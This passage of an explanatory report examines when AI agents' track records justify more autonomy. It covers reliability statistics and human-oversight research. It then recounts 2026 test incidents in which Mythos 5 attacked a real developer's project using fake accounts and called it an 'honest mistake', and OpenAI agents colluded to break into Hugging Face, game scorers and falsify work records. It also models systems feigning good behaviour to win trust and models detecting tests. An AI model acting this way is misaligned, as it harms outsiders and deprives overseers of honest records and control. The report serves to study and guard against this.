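A record can also support a more modest claim about a limited period ahead. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call the period for which the risk stays acceptable the "confidence horizon". As a rough illustration, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 90 per cent chance that, after 90,000 clean tasks, the next 10,000 will also be clean. If the retailer accepts that risk, an agent that handles 2,000 refunds a day can run for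 five days before anyone has to look at the record again. If the retailer expands to 10,000 refunds a day, the horizon is one day. Each clean period increases the number of tasks the horizon covers, so overseers can let operation grow in stages, but if daily volume grows faster than the record, the horizon will cover fewer days.

### Assumptions that fail for AI systems

All of these calculations assume that future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones, that the same system performs them, and that failures are independent. These assumptions often don't hold for AI agents.

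**Tasks change.** Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its setting, and they knew of no way to convert a failure rate from one setting to another. An agent given more autonomy usually gets new tasks too. If only 30 of the refund agent's 3,000 clean tasks were claims above $500, then by the rule of three it could still fail on as many as 10 per cent of such claims. Customers may also change their behaviour once they learn which complaints the agent pays without question.

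One response is to keep a separate record for each type of situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) proposes for machine-learning components in vehicles. This avoids hiding a weakness in an average, but it leaves less evidence for each situation. If a record of 3,000 tasks is split evenly among 30 situations, each has only 100 tasks and a bound of 3 per cent.

The record also has to be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that can fail by braking when it should not or by failing to brake when it should. They find that if the log shows only that a failure occurred, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously. The log may also not show whether the monitor was right. If the car brakes and no crash follows, an analyst has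 to reconstruct what would have happened had it not braked. A retailer has the same problem when its agent refuses a claim and the customer gives up.

Developers replace models, and a new version of an agent may have a better average and still fail where the old one was safe. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far the old version's record can count towards the new one. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident, it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had strong independent reasons to think the old version met its goal but has only the comparison with the old version as evidence for the new one.

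A developer might instead point out that all its earlier models turned out well. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, and with no other information, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight good models in a row give a 90 per cent chance that the ninth is good. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably too generous, since a new product may differ from its predecessors in a way nobody has noticed.

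Thousands of copies of one model can build up a record quickly, but they are more like one employee working in thousands of places than thousands of employees, because they share the same faults. If 250 caseworkers each occasionally misread an unusual medical form, their errors are scattered, whereas if one model misreads it, every copy does so on the same day. An average of 1,000 failures a day could mean 1,000 every day, or none for almost three years and then a million at once.

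Using a second AI system to check the first does not remove the problem, even if a different team built it. Experiments cited by Littlewood and Strigini found that separately written programs failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two systems each fail on one task in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one task in a million. But if all the failures occur among the hardest 1 per cent of tasks, where each system fails a tenth of the time, both fail on one task in 10,000, and the checker misses a hundred times as many failures as it would if they were independent.

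### A system that behaves well in order to be trusted

So far this section has covered only accidental failures. A record of good behaviour is much weaker evidence about a system that behaves well because someone is watching, or because good behaviour will earn it more freedom.

Call a system sound if it would go on behaving well with more autonomy, and unsound if it would not. Let *p* be the probability, before any trials, that the system is sound. Assume that a sound system passes every trial and that an unsound one passes each with probability *q*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the system is sound after *n* passes is

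*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*ⁿ)

If 900 of 1,000 systems are sound, *p* is 0.9. All 900 pass 100 trials. If *q* is 0.99, each unsound system has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 100 trials, so about 37 of the 100 unsound systems also pass. A system with a clean record is then sound with probability 900/937, or 96 per cent. If *q* is 1, all 100 unsound systems pass and the probability is still 90 per cent.

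| Chance that an unsound system passes a trial (*q*) | Probability of soundness after 100 passes | After 3,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96.1% | over 99.99% |
| 0.999 | 90.9% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

The middle row is closely related to the rule of three. An unsound system that slips once in 1,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a slip, so a long record will usually expose it. In the bottom row, no record is long enough to expose the unsound system.

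*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), an economics paper, models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability, so even an enemy has a reason to be helpful while the stakes are small, in order to build trust and eventually exploit it when the stakes are large. A dishonest bookkeeper who could take $60 in her first week does better to wait until the firm lets her sign cheques for $50,000.

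In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) found that adding a small amount of uncertainty about players' payoffs to a game with a fixed number of rounds was enough to give players a reason to establish a reputation early.

Graduated autonomy raises the stakes as the record grows, so it would reward someone who behaved well until the stakes were high enough to make misbehaving worthwhile. Models of this strategy describe people who plan ahead, which an AI system might never do. But developers could produce the same behaviour in a system that doesn't plan, if their training rewarded it for behaving well in situations that look like checks and never covered other situations.

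One reply is that *q* is unlikely to be exactly 1, since an unsound system would have to recognise every trial and never slip. This is a fair point about clumsy systems, but it is less reassuring as systems become more capable, and some current models do notice when they are being tested. It is more useful to design trials that an unsound system would often fail. Suppose overseers create ten situations that look like real, unwatched opportunities to misbehave, and that an unsound system would resist each one only half the time. Only about one unsound system in 1,000 would pass all ten, so ten passes would raise the probability of soundness from 90 to 99.99 per cent. That is stronger evidence than any number of refunds that the agent knew someone would read. However, it is hard to establish that *q* is one half, because overseers cannot infer it from the record of passes.

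### Setting the record against oversight

Even a good estimate of the failure rate does not settle whether to extend autonomy. That also depends on what the extra autonomy is worth, how much a failure costs and how many failures someone catches before they do harm. Autonomy is worth extending when

benefit > failure rate × share of failures not caught × loss

Suppose the retailer saves $1 per task by letting the refund agent act without prior approval, the agent fails seriously once in 1,000 tasks, and each failure costs $5,000. If automatic checks and a short delay before payment let overseers catch 90 per cent of failures in time, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × $5,000, or $0.50 per task. The retailer then gains by extending autonomy if the checks cost less than the remaining $0.50 per task. If overseers catch nothing, the expected loss is $5 per task, and the retailer should keep approving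 refunds in advance.

With these figures, overseers must catch more than 80 per cent of failures for autonomy to pay. Without oversight, the failure rate would have to be below one in 5,000, and the retailer would need 15,000 clean tasks before the rule of three put the upper bound that low. With oversight that catches 90 per cent of failures, 1,500 clean tasks would be enough. Good oversight can therefore replace much of the track record. But if the agent's workload doubles and the same overseers catch only 70 per cent, the expected loss rises to $1.50, even though the agent is as reliable as before.

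The retailer must also decide which failure rate to put into the rule. Winkler and colleagues show that the upper bound can mislead, even though it seems cautious. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Assuming a higher false-alarm rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder. Casey's chance of having it was therefore only 1.8 per cent using the rule of three's upper bound, compared with 5.3 per cent using the average over all the plausible rates.

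The expected loss on the next task should be calculated from the average of the plausible failure rates. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, that average is about one in 3,000 after 3,000 tasks without a failure, a third of the upper bound. The expected loss would then be about $1.67 a task, which is still more than unsupervised autonomy saves. A benefits agency that used the upper bound for its AI system but the observed average for its caseworkers might keep the caseworkers even if the AI system were better. An organisation needs to consider the whole range of plausible rates, not only their average, when a run of failures could ruin it or harm many people at once.

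A record earned under supervision can understate how often the agent fails. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of its mistakes and the retailer counts only those that reach customers, an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks appears to fail once in 10,000. The retailer might remove the reviewers because of that record and then find ten times as many failures reaching customers. The failure rate used in the rule should include every mistake that a reviewer corrected.

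The rule looks different again if the system might be unsound. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it is, and that an unsound agent would cause a $5,000 loss once in every 50 tasks, always in ways the overseers miss. Accidents by a sound agent add 0.9 × $0.50, or $0.45, to the expected loss per task, while the possibility of an unsound agent adds 0.1 × 0.02 × $5,000, or $10. Oversight that works well against accidents does not reduce the $10, and if *q* is 1, neither do more clean refunds.

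The retailer could run better trials, or it could reduce the loss a failure can cause. If ordinary software outside the agent's control blocks any payment above $250, and no failure can cost more than that, the expected loss falls to about $0.52 per task. It is then worth letting the agent issue refunds within the limit on its own, even though the retailer still doesn't know whether the agent is sound.

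## Experiments on how people trust and monitor machines

A retailer that weighs expected losses before giving a refund agent more autonomy needs to know what share of the agent's mistakes people will catch. The retailer could assume 90 per cent, but it would be hard to get people to catch that many. Engineers and psychologists have studied for decades how people supervise machines, mostly industrial controllers, driver-assistance systems and forecasting models. These studies involved earlier machines, and only some of the tasks resemble reviewing an AI agent's work.

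### A simulated milk plant

Around 1990, Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray put people in charge of a simulated pasteurisation plant. A pump moved raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as pasteurised, while hotter milk went to waste and cooler milk returned to the vat. Operators tried to pasteurise as much milk as they could, and chose between automatic and manual control. The researchers introduced faults into the automation and asked the operators how much they trusted it.

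John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators' trust responded to faults with a delay, and that both brief and continuing faults affected it over several trials. Lee used operators' trust in the automatic controllers, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases to model how much they used the controllers. The model explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation.

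In experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust in it, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to independent components. Harmless faults were still evidence of how reliable the automation was, so the operators' reaction to them was not necessarily excessive.

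The more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Lee likewise found that operators checked controllers more often when they didn't trust them. This supports defining trust as reduced monitoring, at least as a description of how people behave. It also means an overseer who trusts a machine too much is less likely to see the faults that would lead them to trust it less.

These experiments were small, and Muir and Moray's seems to have had only six operators in its main comparison. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated it with twelve male students in Japan. As in the original, those who trusted the pump more left it on automatic for longer, but the correlation was modest, at 0.31. Overall, the students used automatic control 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent in the original. To explain the difference,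 Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation and that the students found manual control difficult.

The replication also found a link between trust and use, but it did not reproduce the original finding on how trust develops. Muir and Moray had found that trust depended at first on faith in how the machine would perform in future, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Among the Japanese students, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the replication as failed.

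### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See brought this research together with work on trust between people. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and workload or self-confidence can change it without changing trust, as with the exhausted refund reviewer.

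Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and can lead people to misuse it, while distrust falls short of that capability and can lead them to reject useful help. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of installing them.

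Someone whose trust is about right on average can still fail to distinguish good machines from bad ones. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Suppose a manager is 90 per cent confident in a refund agent that is right 99 per cent of the time, and 88 per cent confident in another that is right only 80 per cent of the time. The manager's trust has poor resolution because it barely changes with a large difference in accuracy.

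Trust should also be specific to the task and the moment. A retailer whose trust has functional specificity might trust the agent with $60 refunds but not $5,000 claims. If its trust has temporal specificity, it would check the agent more closely after the developer replaced the model. Distrust spread within one component of the milk plant, which suggests that people don't always make such distinctions.

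Lee and See identify three bases of trust in automation: performance (what the machine does, including its past reliability), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A track record mainly concerns performance. Lee and See warn that trust with a single basis can be fragile, so a manager who knows only that an agent has usually been right may struggle to interpret its first serious mistake.

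### Complacency and automation bias

People can calibrate their trust in a machine only if they notice how well it is working, and they have little reason to check a reliable one. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this problem in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Automation complacency is inadequate monitoring of an automated task, and it occurs when manual tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is excessive reliance on an imperfect decision aid. It can lead to omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem the aid did not flag, and commission errors, in which someone acts on the aid's wrong advice.

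Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Working in a team did not reliably protect people either.

They argue that attention is central to both. A person with several jobs has to decide where to look, and it usually makes sense to look less at the job a machine does well. Practice can reinforce this habit. If the refund agent makes one mistake in 1,000 proposals, an employee who reads 240 a day will come across a mistake about every four days. If she misses it, she may never find out, so a week of careless checking can still look successful. Training can teach her that the agent makes mistakes, but not which of today's proposals contains one. The European Union's requirement that providers make overseers aware of automation bias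 is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself.

People may also fail to prevent a crash when they are looking at the hazard. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes experiments at Volvo Cars in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automated driving on a test track. After 30 minutes, a vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Researchers had explained the system's limits and the drivers' duty to supervise, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

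The researchers concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act. A camera that tracked their gaze would have recorded them as attentive. Some drivers may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm on a test track, so the crash rate on public roads could differ. A follow-up, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), used data from 54 participants' whole drives to look for earlier behaviour that could predict who would crash. If such behaviour proves a reliable predictor, a car could detect before an emergency that its driver had stopped supervising.

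In the simulator experiment reported in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people began to steer or brake later when supervising the automation than when driving manually, which left less time before a collision.

It is therefore often unfair to blame the person who was supposed to be watching. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. If a retailer dismissed an employee for approving a bad refund among 400 proposals, her replacement would have to review just as many the next day.

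### Misjudging machines in both directions

People can also trust a machine too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described what they called algorithm aversion. They asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well MBA students would perform, and let some of them first watch a statistical model make forecasts. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model or on a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

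Many participants who had watched both the model and the human forecaster still preferred the human, even though the human was usually less accurate. It is reasonable to trust a model less after seeing it make mistakes, but these participants were judging it against perfection when the only alternative was a worse forecaster.

In 2018, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. Allowing small changes is useful to an organisation whose staff reject a good system, but it could also lead them to accept a bad one. If a retailer let employees change each automated refund by up to $2, they might feel more in control, although they could do almost nothing about a mistaken payment of $400.

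In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one task, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received a numerical suggestion and could then revise their guess. They moved further towards the suggestion if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which reduced their accuracy.

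These findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Someone who has not seen a machine make errors may expect too much of it and then overreact to its first error.

But people do not always stop relying on a machine after seeing it fail. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although they could have left the way they came in. The experiment was small, and some participants may have suspected that the emergency was staged.

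Operators' confidence in their own ability affected how much they used automatic control in the milk plant experiment, which may explain the difference. A forecaster may believe they can beat the model, while someone in a smoky corridor may doubt their own judgement even more than the robot's. If so, a retailer needs to know both the agent's error rate and whether its reviewers feel able to do the work themselves to predict whether they will trust the agent too much or too little.

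### Cognitive surrender

A language model can fluently answer almost any question, including those people could have worked out for themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt such answers as their own with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from strategically delegating a particular task to a tool, such as arithmetic to a calculator.

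The two Wharton researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants with a chatbot could consult or ignore it on each question. Hidden instructions made it answer about half of the questions correctly and give confident wrong answers to the rest.

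In the first experiment, people without a chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of questions correctly. People with one scored 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They opened it on only slightly more than half of the questions, but they followed its advice 80 per cent of the time when they opened it and it was wrong.

The 80 per cent figure makes the harm look larger than it was, because many participants would have given the tempting answer anyway. Compared with having no chatbot, wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 14 percentage points, while correct advice raised it by about 25. If *a* is the share of questions on which the chatbot is right, and people use it in the same way whatever its accuracy, the percentage they answer correctly is

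31.5 + 39.5*a*

This exceeds 45.8 when *a* is above about 0.36, so on these puzzles even a chatbot that was wrong half the time improved people's average score.

The chatbot also made people more overconfident. Those who used it rated their confidence at 77 per cent but got about 51 per cent of answers right. Those without it were 65 per cent confident and got 46 per cent right. Participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the others.

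The other two experiments tested whether time pressure, or money and feedback, would change this behaviour. In one, some participants had 30 seconds for each question. In the other, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for every correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for answering alone come from one question that each participant answered without the chatbot. The other figures cover only people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

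| Condition | Answering alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| 30 seconds per question | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

Payment and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 per cent. But frequent users of the chatbot still did much worse when it was wrong than participants did alone. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback together, so they can't say which mattered more. Participants also chose how often to use the chatbot, and frequent users may differ from the rest in other ways. Solving short puzzles is also very different from reviewing an agent's work, where a mistake may lie in one of many steps.

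People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a test of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a machine's capability. A retailer should choose its reviewers by testing whether they catch mistakes rather than by asking how much they trust AI.

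Relying on a machine for a long time may also weaken the skills people need to check its work. Shaw and Nave cite 2025 research on AI-assisted endoscopy reporting that doctors' own diagnostic performance can decline after they repeatedly defer to an AI system. Someone who has spent a year approving an agent's refunds could know the refund policy less well than when they decided every refund themselves.

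### Trust after a failure

Trust can recover after a machine fails, but researchers disagree about how far. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, which Jieun Lee summarises, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even though the fault continued. Operators may have learned to work around the fault, which would make some recovery reasonable.

Experiments with automated driving have found that trust recovers more fully. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) studied drivers whose car occasionally asked them to take control because of a system failure. Their trust fell immediately after a request but otherwise kept rising as the car drove without error. Jieun Lee also concluded that error-free experience can restore trust after a fault.

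An apology or a promise to do better can also repair trust. In a computer-simulated evacuation, Robinette and colleagues (2015) found that either could restore people's trust in a robot after a mistake if the robot offered it when it next asked them to trust it, but not if it did so immediately after the mistake. Neither made the robot better at finding the exit, so the recovered trust was not warranted. AI agents can write a persuasive apology for any mistake. A retailer whose agent has failed would do better to retest it on the cases it got wrong and on similar new ones before restoring its autonomy.

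A way of measuring trust between AI systems could also help measure how much human reviewers trust an AI agent. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures how much an AI agent will give up to verify a partner's work, with and without memory of that partner. The difference isolates the effect of experience with the partner. A retailer could make a similar comparison by giving the same proposals and workload to an experienced reviewer and a newcomer who hasn't worked with the agent. If the experienced reviewer checks much less, tiredness from that day's work is unlikely to be the reason. The retailer would still have to find out whether the agent deserved the reviewer's trust.

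### When experience makes trust warranted

Some of these experiments varied how well a machine worked, which tested whether people's trust in it was warranted. The milk plant's operators responded to faults they could detect. Shaw and Nave's participants were better at rejecting wrong advice when they received feedback and had money at stake.

Experience alone therefore does not reliably produce warranted trust. It can help when failures are common and people learn of them quickly, but a good AI agent may fail rarely and leave no sign of the failure. The Volvo drivers had 30 minutes of nearly faultless driving to learn from, and the researchers' explanation is that some had come to expect the car to handle the obstacle too.

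An organisation can give its reviewers more mistakes to learn from by planting some. If a retailer hides one known mistake in every 50 proposals, an employee who reads 240 a day will see about five, and can learn that evening how many she caught. The retailer can also estimate what share of mistakes its reviewers catch, which it needs to calculate its expected losses. The estimate will be too high if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the agent's own, or if reviewers learn to recognise them. It is also uncertain how long the benefit would last, because Shaw and Nave's participants received feedback over a handful of puzzles, while a refund reviewer would have to stay alert for months.

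## Tests of AI systems and of the people and tools that oversee them

A retailer can test its refund agent much as it tests its reviewers, by planting cases with a known right answer and recording what the agent does. Developers and government institutes run similar tests on new models. The results support giving a system more autonomy only if good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour when the system has more freedom.

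The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests leading AI models, has tried to make its tests resemble real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, though two of the models often refused to do some of the work. The models could not reliably tell the test runs from records of real use, but the researchers still list awareness of being tested as a limitation. A different test at the Institute went badly wrong a few months later.

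### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to the Institute's *Incident Report*, it ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off because it wanted to know what the models could do. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

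One of them was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only to selected cybersecurity partners. After permitted methods failed, it concluded that the target network used software from GitHub, a public site where developers share code, and chose to attack a project there that belonged to a real developer with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to fix it and tried to add the malicious code again. The developer never accepted the code. Scientific American reported that the Institute discovered the incident because general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and that it found no evidence of harm to anyone.

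The UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs of seven models, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. The designers of some challenges had mistakenly prohibited use of the network needed to solve them. Mythos 5 received these faulty instructions in ten runs and tried the forbidden route anyway in seven.

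These rates come from a powerful model that had its safeguards off and was told to break into something, so they are a poor guide to how often a refund agent would cheat. However, The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic as saying that the underlying failures are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents. Agents in ordinary jobs also get tasks that they cannot complete by permitted means.

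### Telling the model that its victim was real

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack by replaying the incident with different information. A model on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model carry on in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether continuing was within the scope of the task and whether it would harm a real person.

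The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, including those with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

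The explicit prohibition therefore had a large effect, while the facts about the victim had no measurable effect. A refund agent might likewise say correctly, when asked, that it must not pay a claim without a receipt, and then pay one late in a long job. What an agent says it would do is weak evidence of what it will do. The retailer should at least write its limits as instructions instead of hoping that the agent infers them. But a rate of 3 in 25, or 12 per cent, is far too high for a limit that matters, so the retailer would also need ordinary software that blocks the payment.

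Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. This result depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in three models, including Mythos 5.

Mythos 5's mistakes about the developer all favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. It usually cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, though many human developers keep such a file. In about one answer in eight, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it was released that year. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they lack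 details of the training.

Anthropic also ran replays and measured how often models would start the attack from a particular point in the record. Mythos 5 did so 83 per cent of the time, and three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. XenoSpectrum adds that models which recognised the harm early were less likely to attack, but they almost never stopped once they had begun. If other agents behave similarly, an approval step is most useful before the first consequential action.

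Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its generally released models would have flagged the attack. That may be right, but a model's motivated reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. In a separate incident with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### Better behaviour or better guessing

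Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model held back, they read its written reasoning to find out why.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
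| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two clean records at the bottom are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to be difficult, and a more capable model might not find it so. Opus 5.5 gave the right reason for holding back, but recent Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5, were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment (whether they act as people intend) than Mythos 5, which wrote down that suspicion in only 2 per cent of runs.

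Anthropic and the Institute agree that the newer models attacked less. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, but the Institute says it cannot separate the effect of training from that of the models' greater awareness of being tested.

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its reason for behaving well may disappear when it starts work. This is one way an unsound system could pass every trial, and, as noted earlier, no number of passes would expose it. Opus 5.5 had 300 runs without trying to deliver an attack, so the rule of three would put its rate of such attempts below 1 per cent. If, for example, it took 240 of those runs to be tests, only the other 60 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper bound would rise to 5 per cent. Both bounds assume that the runs were independent, although they were three attempts at each of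 100 scenarios. The second also assumes that the model writes down every suspicion it has.

A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in deployment, because it concludes that nobody can be harmed. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the responses it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32 per cent figure may overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still think evaluators should take such attacks seriously, because the targets were out of scope even within the simulation and Mythos 5 had attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated.

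More realistic tests would help with both kinds of awareness. Another option is to monitor the model during real work while limiting what it can do. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues from this that control should depend more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation than on tests before release. A model doing real work has no simulation to detect, but it may still know that it is being monitored, so this evidence addresses awareness of being tested better than awareness of being monitored.

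### The break-in at Hugging Face

Also in July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to study the agents' records on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

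The test's designers had, by oversight, given many of these agents impossible tasks, and the agents still looked for a way to get a passing score. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

The agents also believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read the records of their work to check whether they had solved the task properly. They still cheated, and many put effort into altering the records. METR found falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, all on a small scale. Anyone who grants autonomy on the basis of a track record should therefore keep that record where the agent cannot change it.

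Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If so, a fall in detected cheating could mean that models are cheating less or that overseers are catching less of it, and a developer could not tell which from the count alone.

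METR studied a single episode, and one of the models involved was an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The investigation is strong evidence that agents can do these things together, but it doesn't show how often agents do them in ordinary use. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also say that wanting other companies to invite investigators in future affected some of their editing choices, though they stand by the report's conclusions.

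METR has since called for investigations into what causes such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. A company that restores an agent's autonomy sooner than that may do so before anyone knows why the agent misbehaved.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents in the Hugging Face attack also influenced one another. Within a few hours of the first message on the board, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. One agent began coordinating the others, and METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that led back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group, and together they achieved things that none could have managed alone. Many had started looking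 for ways to cheat before they found the board, so it is hard to tell how many would have behaved properly on their own.

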